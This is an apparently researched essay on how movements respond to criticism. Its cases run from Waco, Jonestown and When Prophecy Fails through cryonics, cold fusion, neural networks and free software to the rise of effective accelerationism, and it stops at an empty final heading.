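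The government made mistakes, but it had good reasons to intervene, because Koresh had stockpiled weapons and had sex with underage girls. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fire. Five days before the fire, Koresh had promised to surrender once he finished writing an explanation of the seven seals in the Book of Revelation. Some scholars of religion think he meant it, but he had broken an earlier promise to come out, and nobody can know whether he would have kept this one.

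At Jonestown, the outside threat was smaller and the group's internal problems were larger. Jim Jones led the Peoples Temple, an American church with a socialist message. By 1976, while the church was still based in California, he had tested some close followers by telling them that the wine they had just drunk was poison. So he was already rehearsing mass death before the worst of the outside criticism. In 1977, as a magazine prepared to publish former members' accounts of abuse, Jones and hundreds of followers moved to Jonestown, the church's settlement in the jungle of Guyana.

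Members of Peoples Temple at Jonestown had little independent news. Jones read his own version of world events over loudspeakers, and staff censored the mail. Relatives campaigned to get people out, and Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate in November 1978. When about fifteen members asked to leave with Ryan, Temple gunmen attacked the party at a nearby airstrip and killed Ryan and four others. Jones told the remaining members that soldiers would come and torture their children. That day, 909 people died at the settlement, most of them from cyanide, and about a third were minors.

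Ryan's visit threatened Jones mainly because people wanted to leave. It would have done little harm to a group whose members were free to leave and could check what their leader told them. The historian of religion Catherine Wessinger distinguishes between groups that outsiders assault, such as the Branch Davidians, and fragile groups like the Peoples Temple, whose leaders turn to violence because internal weaknesses and outside opposition together threaten their goals.

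Waco and Jonestown are famous because they ended so badly. Many other religious groups have faced hostile newspapers, worried parents and police investigations without killing anyone. The two cases show how pressure, isolation and a leader's control can combine, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely a disaster is.

### When Prophecy Fails

Another famous case concerns a group whose central belief turned out to be wrong. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

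No saucers came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the members had avoided publicity before that night but then became eager to talk to reporters and win converts. The book explained this change with Festinger's idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Each new convert would ease that discomfort by making the members feel more certain that they had been right. The book became the standard evidence that disproof can strengthen belief.

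Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's main claims were false. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) shows that the group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had sent editors a warning about the flood. The psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* had in September. Riecken's notes from December 18 mention "a great deal of proselytizing".

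The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who came to the door. The psychologists described this as part of a period with little recruitment. After a first promised rescue failed, Martin spent about an hour and a half with a visiting sergeant, which the psychologists presented as an example of the group's new zeal.

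The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers believed Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead said passionately that he had given up too much to stop believing, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the canceled flood.

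Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from aliens. Martin took the sudden arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her beliefs. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group.

The group soon broke up. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. She went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, but Kelly found no defense of the failed prophecy in any of them.

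Some of the original account is accurate. At least a few members kept believing for several days, and one was still writing to Martin for messages in January. Martin and the Laugheads never stopped believing in aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this, because their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies in effect that the relevant belief is the prophecy, and that many people who had never met Martin also believed in aliens. But Laughead told the same UFO magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which sounds more like explaining away a mistake than admitting one.

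Decades of laboratory experiments support the theory of cognitive dissonance, so it doesn't depend on this one group either, although a large replication in 2024 failed to reproduce one of the classic results. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the group responded to disproof by holding on to the prophecy and recruiting much harder.

Later studies of other groups also count against the idea that disproof makes believers recruit harder. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s found that its members kept their beliefs after a prophecy failed but didn't rush to convert others. Failed predictions reduced the Jehovah's Witnesses' efforts to recruit. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. Groups that base a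 prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on one person's revelations. By analogy, a movement that trusted a single forecaster's date for an AI disaster might be more likely to collapse when the date passed than one that relied on evidence from many people.

The effect of outside criticism on Martin's group is hard to isolate, because events had also refuted the prophecy. Newspapers ridiculed its members, Laughead lost a university job, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. The psychologists thought these legal troubles had broken up a group that still believed, while Kelly thinks its members had stopped believing in the prophecy. On either account, the attacks didn't produce a larger or more determined movement.

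### Conditions that seem to matter

Researchers have rarely tested these conditions separately, and the conditions often occur together. For example, a group in a remote settlement has few outside ties, and its leader can easily control what news members hear.

| Condition | Hardening is more likely when | Hardening is less likely when | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or sanction | Outsiders punish members, who see it as persecution | Outsiders give reasons and threaten no penalty | Fairly strong that arguments rarely backfire; mixed for sanctions |
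| Indiscriminate or targeted | Peaceful members and bystanders suffer too | Only people who broke the law suffer | Moderate; several countries, but mostly ones where violence occurred |
| Open or closed routes to influence | Members can gain nothing by compromising | Members can win office or concessions | Weak to moderate; the studies of parties conflict, and ETA's violence rose as Spain opened up |
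| Leaders' control of information | Members hear about the outside world mainly from their leader | Members can check what their leader tells them | Weak; a few extreme cases such as Jonestown |
| Ties outside the group | Members have cut off family, friends and ordinary work | Members keep relationships and jobs that they could return to | Weak; case histories in which isolation came with other problems |

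## What became of earlier technology movements that outsiders rejected?

The five movements described here all survived. Several lost money, journals and recruits because outsiders rejected them, but rejection seldom changed what members believed. The movements that outsiders excluded most built their own facilities, conferences and publications. One of the five was right about its technology and another was almost certainly wrong, but their members were about equally determined.

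### Cryonics

Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, hoping that future medicine can repair and revive them. Robert Ettinger, a Michigan physics teacher, argued for this in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and the movement froze its first patient, James Bedford, in January 1967. Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things, seemed like natural allies.

A few cryobiologists did help the cryonics movement at first. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) describes how a New York group with a body to freeze and no experience phoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe in July 1968 and got practical advice. Rowe later became known for repeating that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed the cryobiologists on the movement's scientific advisory board to resign. Darwin's history is partisan, since he is a former president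 of the cryonics organization Alcor and admits to being one of the "generals" in this war. Parts of it also rest on private conversations.

In 1981 Harold Meryman, the president of the Society for Cryobiology, drafted a statement that selling people a chance of revival "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". By-law changes that took effect in September 1982 allowed two-thirds of the society's governors to refuse or expel anyone who practiced or promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Alcor's *Cryonics January 1983* (1983) reports that 46% of the society's approximately 395 members voted on the changes, 92% of them in favor.

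The Society also used its journal against cryonicists. In 1985 its board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists about cooling dogs, although the research was unrelated to freezing the dead. According to Darwin, a supervisor had already threatened to fire one organ researcher for being signed up for cryonics. The researcher wore the movement's medical bracelet on an ankle, where colleagues wouldn't see it. A director of the Society later told its lawyer that members who kept such beliefs private were of little concern. The critics of cryonics had hardened too, setting stricter boundaries while members who disagreed learned to keep quiet.

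Cryonicists changed their tactics more than their beliefs. Darwin writes that they answered criticism mildly until the mid-1970s, tried to reopen talks, and became militant in the 1980s. They argued with cryobiologists on television and threatened to sue over accusations of fraud, which then mostly stopped. Darwin attributes the new tone partly to anger at the Society. But he also says that cryonicists had become richer, better educated and better at debating, so they might have become more combative even if the Society had left them alone.

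Cryonicists also started to do more for themselves. Darwin alleges that Meryman threatened a manufacturer with a boycott unless it stopped selling them vessels for storing bodies. The only source is an anonymous manager at the company. Whatever the reason, the vessels became hard to get, and Ettinger's Cryonics Institute began building its own. Alcor's members raised the money to have one made and learned to store bodies without relying on a commercial firm.

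The cryonics movement grew slowly. An encyclopedia entry on doc.surf puts Alcor's membership at 50 in 1985, and Alcor counted 1,397 members at the end of 2021. Scientists' hostility can't have helped, but indifference may have mattered more. In the January 1983 newsletter, Robert Brakeman argued that the movement's greatest problem was that people didn't know it existed. The same issue describes a plan to recruit the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who had promoted cryonics in hundreds of radio and television appearances. The cryonicists offered to freeze him for free, but he declined.

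The Society dropped the by-law in December 2017. Its 2018 statement treats cryonics as a personal choice, though still "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Darwin had predicted in 1991 that success in freezing organs would make cryobiologists more hostile. There is little sign of that so far, though the science has advanced a lot. *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026) describes work at the University of Minnesota with kidneys kept at −150°C. *Científicos consiguen revivir la actividad en el cerebro de un ratón criogenizado* (Xataka Ciencia, 2026) reports that researchers restored activity in a frozen mouse brain. Neither result shows that anyone now in storage can be revived. Researchers can choose healthy tissue and freeze it under good conditions, while cryonicists have to wait until a person has died.

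A Russian news report, РИА Новости's *Россия занимает второе место в мире по числу крионированных пациентов* (2026), counts 740 people in cryonic storage worldwide, 566 of them in the United States. It relies partly on a cofounder of a Russian cryonics company. Fortune (2024) reports that the typical customer of Tomorrow Biostasis, a newer German company, is 30 to 40 years old and works in technology.

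Doctors are less dismissive of cryonics than one might expect. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians how plausible they found future revival. About 28% called it somewhat or very plausible and 47% somewhat or very implausible. Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a cryonics company. The Cryonics Society's news page, *FutureNews*, reported the 28% but not the 47%, and concluded that "the medical consensus is growing". The survey could not show growth, because there was no earlier survey of this kind to compare it with.

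### Molecular nanotechnology

Cryonicists need some way to repair frozen cells, and Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed one. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Some could copy themselves. Drexler also warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "gray goo". That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. Their followers overlapped with cryonicists and transhumanists, from whom effective accelerationism later took some of its ideas.

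The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two objections:

- **Fat fingers:** An assembler would have to control every atom near a reaction, and there isn't room for that many manipulators.
- **Sticky fingers:** Atoms would stick to the manipulators and not let go where they were needed.

Drexler replied that assemblers wouldn't need fingers because they would bring whole molecules together and let them react, much as enzymes do. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said that assemblers would use dry machinery and resembled enzymes only in bringing reactants together. Smalley never accepted this, and in the end he turned from the chemistry to accuse Drexler and "people around you"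 of having "scared our children".

By then the US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, but not on Drexler's version. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most of its money went to materials science, chemistry and electronics. In 2003 Congress authorized another $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called for one on molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Researchers whose grants depended on public goodwill had a good reason to keep gray goo out of the program, whether or not they thought the chemistry would work.

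In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well the molecular machines Drexler proposed would perform, and recommended experiments. The committee was more favorable to Drexler than Smalley had been, but no large program followed.

Drexler became more moderate in public. In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories wouldn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so nobody had a reason to build anything capable of becoming gray goo. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler wrote of "atomically precise manufacturing". The criticism probably encouraged this change, although his 1992 technical book had already described factories that didn't rely on such machines.

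Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists have learned to design new proteins and fold DNA into simple machines, which Drexler's supporters see as steps toward an assembler and skeptics see as ordinary biochemistry. The people who had rejected the movement took over its name, "nanotechnology," which now usually refers to things like coatings, particles and chip parts.

### Cold fusion

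On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell on a laboratory bench. They had run an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap and almost unlimited energy.

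Physicists objected that the cell released too few neutrons for its heat to come from fusion. When deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat from fusion would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone who stood next to the cell for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons had reported about 40,000 a second, and other physicists doubted even that figure. Believers had to suppose that palladium allowed some unknown reaction that gave off heat but hardly any neutrons.

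The reception turned hostile within weeks. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in May, speakers described failed attempts to reproduce the results, and the physicist Steven Koonin blamed incompetence and possibly delusion. In November a government panel advised against a special research program. Editors at leading journals lost interest, and working on the subject could easily ruin a young scientist's career.

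Perhaps a few hundred researchers kept working on cold fusion. Fleischmann and Pons continued in France for several years with money connected to Toyota. Supporters have held international conferences since 1990 and later founded a journal. Most of them now call the subject low-energy nuclear reactions, a name that attracts less ridicule. Some have gone beyond the original claims, saying that ordinary hydrogen can react in nickel and that these experiments turn one element into another. In a 2002 book, the sociologist Bart Simon called the field "undead science" because its members kept producing experiments and papers long after most other scientists had declared it dead.

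In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion, which cost about $10 million and involved some 30 researchers. They tried to reproduce several kinds of experiment, including some that used palladium and deuterium and others that heated metal powders in hydrogen. In 2019 Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. The project tested the claims much better than ridicule did, because the team wanted to find an effect and took the believers' recipes seriously. But the team had trouble packing as much deuterium into palladium as some believers consider necessary, so believers could reply that nobody had tested the effect properly.

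The stigma has weakened since. In 2023 the US energy agency ARPA-E awarded $10 million to eight projects on low-energy nuclear reactions. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported that packing palladium with deuterium by electrolysis raised the fusion rate by about 15% in a small reactor. The result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons. The reactor fires fast deuterium ions into the metal, which physicists already knew could cause fusion, and it produced roughly a billionth of a watt while using about 15 watts.

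### Neural networks

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built a machine called the perceptron that learned to sort simple images. It was an early neural network, a system of connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Rosenblatt thought such networks could lead to general intelligence and told reporters so. In the rival approach, symbolic AI, programmers wrote rules for manipulating symbols, such as words or logical statements.

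In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI, proved that perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, couldn't do some basic tasks. One is "exclusive or", which means answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the answer should be no, so the threshold can't be below zero. When only one input is on, the answer should be yes, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

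A network with an extra layer of units can solve this. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output is yes only if the first is active and the second isn't. Rosenblatt knew that additional layers helped, but nobody yet had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they wrongly guessed that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile".

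Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that the official history was a product of symbolic AI's success. In that history, Minsky and Papert's book ended neural network research by showing that further progress was impossible, so researchers had to abandon it. Researchers at the time read the proofs in several ways, but the official version prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own funding and authorities. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quotes a Navy research director on how much more money ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt.

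Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Others continued research on neural networks in psychology, brain research and engineering, often without calling it AI. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks in Edinburgh in 1972. His supervisor had just lost faith in them and kept suggesting that he change subjects. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Interest revived, then faded again in the 1990s. It returned after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and has stayed strong since. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on them.

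After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the winners changed the official account of the debate, as Olazaran points out. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert complains that the new version is a fairy tale that casts him as one of the villains, and suggests that this romance added to the field's appeal. He did admit that some hostility had gone into the book. But a movement that remembers its critics as persecutors may forget that they were partly right. The networks that eventually worked needed better training methods, far more data and much faster computers than Rosenblatt had.

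### Free software and open source

The dispute over free software was about values. In 1983, Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced a plan to write a complete operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share. He considered it wrong to sell software while denying people those freedoms. His Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, wrote a license that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Many companies regarded free software as a threat to their business, or as a hobby.

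In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, said it would publish its browser's source code. Some programmers saw a chance to win over other companies, but they worried that executives would take the "free" in "free software" to mean "worth nothing" and would dislike being told that their products were immoral. At a meeting in California that February, Christine Peterson, the cofounder of the Foresight Institute, suggested the term "open source". Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens soon founded the Open Source Initiative to promote it, arguing that sharing code produces better software.

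Stallman rejected the name "open source" because it left out freedom. The two camps approved nearly all the same licenses and often worked on the same programs, so they differed mainly in their reasons. Perens came to think that open source was drawing attention away from the case for freedom, and he left the Open Source Initiative within about a year of its founding.

The fiercest commercial attacks came after the split, so they can't have caused it. Leaked Microsoft memos from late 1998 discussed how to fight Linux, the best-known free operating system, and in 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called it a "cancer". An opportunity caused the split, as with the political parties that moderated when they had a chance of joining a government. Pragmatists changed their language because they stood to gain, and those who cared most about the principle refused.

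The pragmatists succeeded commercially. Linux runs all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers and, as part of Android, most smartphones. Even Microsoft paid $7.5 billion in 2018 for GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. The Free Software Foundation is still small, and so strict that it won't endorse Debian, a well-known version of Linux made by volunteers, because Debian also makes non-free programs available. By Stallman's standards the pragmatists' success achieved little, since most people use phones and online services whose software they can't change.

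### How the cases compare

| Movement | Kind of criticism | Money and journals | Could reality settle it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Argument, stigma, and a formal ban by a scientific society | Mostly members' money; lost access to the Society's journal | A revival would prove it right, but believers can always wait longer | Small and growing; relations with scientists have improved |
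| Molecular nanotechnology | Argument and some stigma | Published, but got little of the public money | Yes, if someone builds an assembler; failure so far proves little | The name survived with another meaning |
| Cold fusion | Failed replications, then strong stigma | Lost most grants and leading journals; private donors helped | Largely, because other laboratories could repeat the experiments | A small community persists without a convincing demonstration |
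| Neural networks | Mathematical proof, and rivalry over funding | Less money, but members could still publish in nearby fields | Yes, because anyone could test whether a network worked | Became the dominant form of AI |
| Free software | Commercial hostility and ridicule | Volunteers, donations, and later large companies | Partly; it could show that the software worked, but not that freedom matters most | Split; the pragmatic wing spread everywhere |

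Exclusion seems to have encouraged separate institutions in the two cases where it was harshest. Cryonicists made their own storage vessels, and cold fusion researchers set up their own conferences and journal. These institutions kept the groups alive but also made it easier to work without skeptics. Reviewers at a cold fusion journal, for example, are likely to believe in the effect already. Neural network researchers were luckier because they could still publish in psychology and engineering, where colleagues with no stake in the quarrel checked their work. Separate institutions aren't always a response to rejection, however. Free software had its own from the start because Stallman wanted an alternative to commercial software.

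None of the five movements became violent. Their critics controlled grants, journals and markets, while the movements that took up arms had usually faced police and prisons.

### Persistence as evidence

A neural network researcher in 1975 and a cold fusion researcher in 1995 both worked in small fields with little money. Both could have said that critics had stopped reading the results, that funders followed fashion, and that great discoveries were often ridiculed at first. Darwin compares cryonicists to the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, and to Semmelweis and Lister, the doctors who championed antiseptic methods. People in any rejected movement can make such comparisons, whether or not the evidence supports their claims.

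A rejected movement's persistence is evidence that it is right only if right movements persist more often than wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 rejected movements are right, and 80% of both the right and the wrong ones persist for twenty years. That leaves 8 right ones and 72 wrong ones, so a surviving movement still has a 10% chance of being right. Right movements may persist somewhat more often, since success attracts money and encouragement, but then their successes are better evidence than their persistence.

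Neural networks stood out because they produced a series of results that outsiders could use. Banks used them to read checks in the 1990s, when most AI researchers still preferred other methods. After more than thirty-five years, and with better instruments, cold fusion researchers still have no device that a skeptic can switch on and see working. Cryonics is harder to judge because its central claim may stay untestable for a century, although experiments on organs and brains can already show whether some of the necessary steps are possible.

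The choice of cases also distorts the picture. People remember neural networks because they succeeded and cold fusion because it was a scandal. Cryonicists keep careful archives, while movements that gave up early left far fewer records. In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin and others thought they had found a new form of water, later called polywater, and for a few years it attracted researchers around the world. Critics argued that the samples were contaminated, and the field disappeared after Deryagin agreed in 1973.

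Polywater never became much of an identity, which may be why its supporters could give it up. But five famous survivors can't show how often criticism ends a movement, just as the religious groups that outlived a failed prophecy can't show how often such failures end a group. Listing every technology movement that scientists were ridiculing in 1970 and tracing what became of each would give a much fairer sample.

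## How did effective accelerationism grow out of criticism of the tech industry?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a reply to people who thought the tech industry was doing harm. Its founders were engineers who felt that their colleagues had become ashamed of technology, and they chose a name that mocked effective altruism. Famous investors took up the label in 2023, but by 2026 few people still used it. People with far more money still pursued its policy aims, for their own reasons. Criticism explains the movement's tone and timing better than it explains what happened to those aims.

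### The backlash against tech

For much of the 2010s, Americans admired startup founders. That changed after the 2016 election, when many people blamed social media companies for Donald Trump's victory. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova describes how people in the industry lost their sense of identity and split into factions. Some accepted the criticism, including Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigned against the harms of social media. Others turned to bloggers who wanted to replace democracy with monarchy. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. Garry Tan, now president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, became heavily involved in San Francisco politics.

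Technologists therefore responded to the same criticism in several ways, and some joined the critics. Asparouhova is a sympathetic observer and didn't survey anyone, so we can't tell how many people responded in each way. But the range of responses shows that attacking technologists doesn't simply make them defiant.

E/acc came out of late-night voice chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked at large tech companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. The best known, "Beff Jezos", was a physicist who had quit such a job in disgust after three years. He sold a car and moved back in with his parents to start a company. Jezos complained that engineers working on powerful technology hated themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and he wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes.

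Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a tweet in May 2022 and later admitted that it was partly a joke. Asparouhova writes that e/acc was clearer about what it opposed, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about what it supported. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who thinks such labels appeal to people in tech because they offer a good cause and "a common enemy".

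Many of those enemies worked in the tech industry themselves. E/acc's founders called anyone who wanted to slow technology down a "decel". They applied the word to cautious engineers as much as to regulators, which made outsiders of their own colleagues.

### A doctrine from physics

The founders set out their beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published in a newsletter on July 10, 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and use it up. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

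1. Life captures energy and copies itself, so the universe favors it.
2. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, so the universe favors that too.
3. Companies and states are like larger organisms made of people. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence.
4. Governments can't predict such a complicated system well enough to steer it, so they should let it adapt by itself.
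5. Intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, so nobody should insist that it stay human.

The fourth step relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that links how much fitness varies within a population to how fast its average fitness rises. If three companies of equal size grow by factors of 1, 2 and 3 over a decade, their average growth factor is 2. Weighted by their final sizes of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 14/6, or about 2.3, because the fastest grower counts for more. If all three had doubled, the weighted average would still be 2. On this view, rules that make companies more alike would slow progress.

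The arithmetic is right, but it concerns only growth, and the fastest-growing company could sell insulin or cigarettes. The bigger problem is the step from what the universe favors to what people should do. One reader replied to the newsletter with a story about a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because the universe wants her nutrients for younger living things. Regulators and effective altruists also emerged from the same universe, so it is hard to see why they should count as obstacles to its will.

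Many supporters had little interest in this. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that e/acc simply meant solving the problems of progress with more progress. But for the engineer Rohan Pandey, the "thermodynamic will of the universe" was the whole point.

### The argument over AI risk

In March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of several leading labs signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded in June with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that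 he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, so by his own account criticism provoked at least this essay.

Andreessen's essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, mixes argument with insult. He contends that AI is code that people own and control, with no desires of its own, and asks what evidence would prove the worriers wrong. He also borrows an economist's story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks sincere worriers about AI will likewise help large companies get rules that keep out competitors. That argument is serious, but he also writes that AI risk has become a "cult" and that its researchers "are paid to be doomers". Those remarks accuse the researchers of dishonesty and give them no other claim to answer.

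*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October, went much further than the June essay. The earlier essay had mostly addressed fears about AI one at a time, while the manifesto is a creed, with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". In a section called "The Enemy", he blames a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" conducted under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". VentureBeat called the list of enemies "shocking". Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and invites the people who hold those ideas to join him. The list of "patron saints" at the end begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, ahead of Adam Smith.

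The movement's supporters also began to see attacks where there may have been none. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, one young entrepreneur called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". A person familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that fears of extinction had played little part in the decision.

In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 New York Times column, Roose recalls that people in Washington had started warning about e/acc's influence, and that its followers took the warnings as proof they had "trolled the right people". A few weeks earlier, hundreds of people had danced at an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die".

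Some of the warnings came from people friendly to technology. The musician Grimes, who played at that party despite disagreeing with the movement, had told its founders in March that they were "freaking people out" and would provoke demands for regulation. Fortune (2023) reports that the columnist Ezra Klein, who wants government to build more and faster, wrote in October that treating so much of society with contempt would turn people against growth. Neither warning seems to have changed the founders' tone.

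### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On December 1, 2023, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) revealed in Forbes that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. Forbes had matched details that Jezos let slip to facts about Verdon, then had an audio expert compare recordings of the two. The expert found that the speaker in one Jezos recording was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Forbes justified the story by pointing to Jezos's growing influence. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, though he hadn't wanted his name to come out.

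The unmasking did not weaken e/acc. Forbes reported that the account had 50,000 followers, and Santiago Cortés, writing shortly afterward, reported 67,100. Some of the new followers were surely onlookers, and the first figure may have been out of date. A week after the Forbes article, Verdon told his side of the story alongside bayeslord on a sympathetic podcast, Upstream's *E36* (2023). Roose thought the movement had lost some of its mystique but none of its followers' enthusiasm.

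Verdon was also unusually safe from punishment by an employer, because he had already left Google and was running his own AI hardware company, Extropic. An engineer who still worked at Google and posted under a pseudonym could have drawn a different lesson from the story and stopped posting without anyone noticing.

### From memes to elections

Calls to regulate AI led to bills in 2024. California's legislature passed one that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That July, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on his first day back in office, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".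 But when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

The investors then tried to change who sat in legislatures by funding Leading the Future, which set out to defeat candidates who favor stricter rules, as Moore reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists donations of $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman. The network's supporters believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects big companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states, a program that does not include thermodynamics.

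The main target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the PAC and a rival network that favors regulation spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Bores lost the primary in June 2026 but thought the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

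By the autumn the super PACs were spending more cautiously. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and it had $34 million in the bank at its last report. E/acc supporters had enjoyed being hated, but a political committee needs its candidates to win, and its managers could see that being associated with AI might lose them votes.

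### Did the movement die, or did it win?

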